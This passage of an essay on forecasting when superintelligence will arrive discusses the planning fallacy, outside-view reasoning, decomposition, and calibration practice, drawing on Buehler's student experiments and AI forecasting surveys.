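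This distinction helps explain why the errors changed direction. The founders thought hard work on existing methods would produce a thinking machine within a generation, but the methods were wrong and better ones took decades to find. By the early 2020s researchers had neural networks that kept improving as companies spent more on computing. Some of the LEAP experts with low forecasts still thought language models could not be creative enough for advanced mathematics. They expected that to require a new idea, but improved versions of the same kind of model soon produced the mathematical results. This is better evidence than an analogy from student essays, because the experts gave their reasons in writing before the results came in.

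The boundary between progress that needs insight and progress that money can buy is also moving. OpenAI reportedly used up to 10,000 AI agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. If companies can get new ideas by running more machines, progress that once depended on insight will become easier to predict. Nobody knows whether this will work for the problems that still separate today's AI from superintelligence.

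### Three remedies

The usual advice for avoiding the planning fallacy is to take the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar cases turned out and ignoring the details of the current one. Buehler and colleagues tested a version of this on 123 students who had one or two weeks to complete the computer exercise. Students given no special instructions expected to take 5.5 days and took 6.8. Asking students to recall earlier assignments made little difference. A third group had to work out when they would finish if they kept to their usual habits, and describe how that might happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0.

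The average prediction was now right because some students had become too pessimistic and offset those who were still too optimistic. Individual predictions were no better, missing by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 for students without instructions. The outside view may therefore improve the median of a large survey without making any one person's date for superintelligence more accurate.

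Forecasting from earlier cases also works only if those cases are similar. *Planning Fallacy* recommends it for projects that broadly resemble earlier ones, and suggests asking an experienced outsider how long the earlier projects took. Even the students' own history was a poor guide. They remembered finishing assignments about a day before the deadline, but those given two weeks for the exercise finished it almost five days early.

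A forecast for superintelligence depends largely on which past cases the forecaster chooses. Looking at 1960s predictions of thinking machines will move the date later, as Novella's doubling rule does, while looking at benchmark forecasts since 2022 will move it earlier. The Riemann hypothesis shows another difficulty. In 2012 it had been open for 153 years. If 2012 was a random point in the time the problem would stay open, the chance of a proof within the next 14 years was 14 ÷ (153 + 14), or about 8%. Events with an 8% chance do happen, but the calculation also assumed that the future would resemble a past in which only people worked on the problem.

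The second remedy is to split a question into parts. Colby College suggests replacing "homework" with a list of smaller tasks, which may make people less likely to underestimate the total. A list of steps towards AI can likewise reveal a step that a forecaster forgot. But splitting tends to make dates later whether or not they were too early. In AI Impacts' surveys, people who had first considered several individual jobs gave much later dates for automating all jobs than others gave for automating all tasks. Nobody can tell which answer was better until machines can do all of this work.

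A related technique is to consider why one's first answer might be wrong. *Overconfident Pessimism* cites an experiment in which people gave ranges they felt 80% sure contained the right answer, but only 30 to 40% of the ranges did. When people estimated the low end and the high end in separate stages, the figure rose to nearly 60%. An AI forecaster could do the same by thinking separately about how superintelligence might arrive surprisingly soon and what might delay it for decades. One commenter proposed imagining that the technology exists twenty years from now and asking how people developed it. This might help someone who is too sceptical, but imagining a plausible route also makes an unlikely scenario seem likely, so it could make an enthusiast's date worse.

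Of the three, keeping score is the best supported, at least for short-range questions. It means writing down probabilities and later checking how well calibrated they were. Several studies found that people who practised on one subject became better calibrated on others. Muehlhauser thought it likely that practice on short-range questions also improves long-range forecasts, but he knew of no study that had tested this.

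A written record also makes it harder to excuse a wrong forecast. In Buehler and colleagues' experiment, students who finished late were more likely than the others to blame something temporary, and so had less reason to change their next prediction. Muehlhauser advises recording plenty of forecasts that something will not happen, as well as forecasts that it will, to guard against too much pessimism. Wilbur Wright's forecast of fifty years might be unknown today if he hadn't admitted to it in a 1908 speech.
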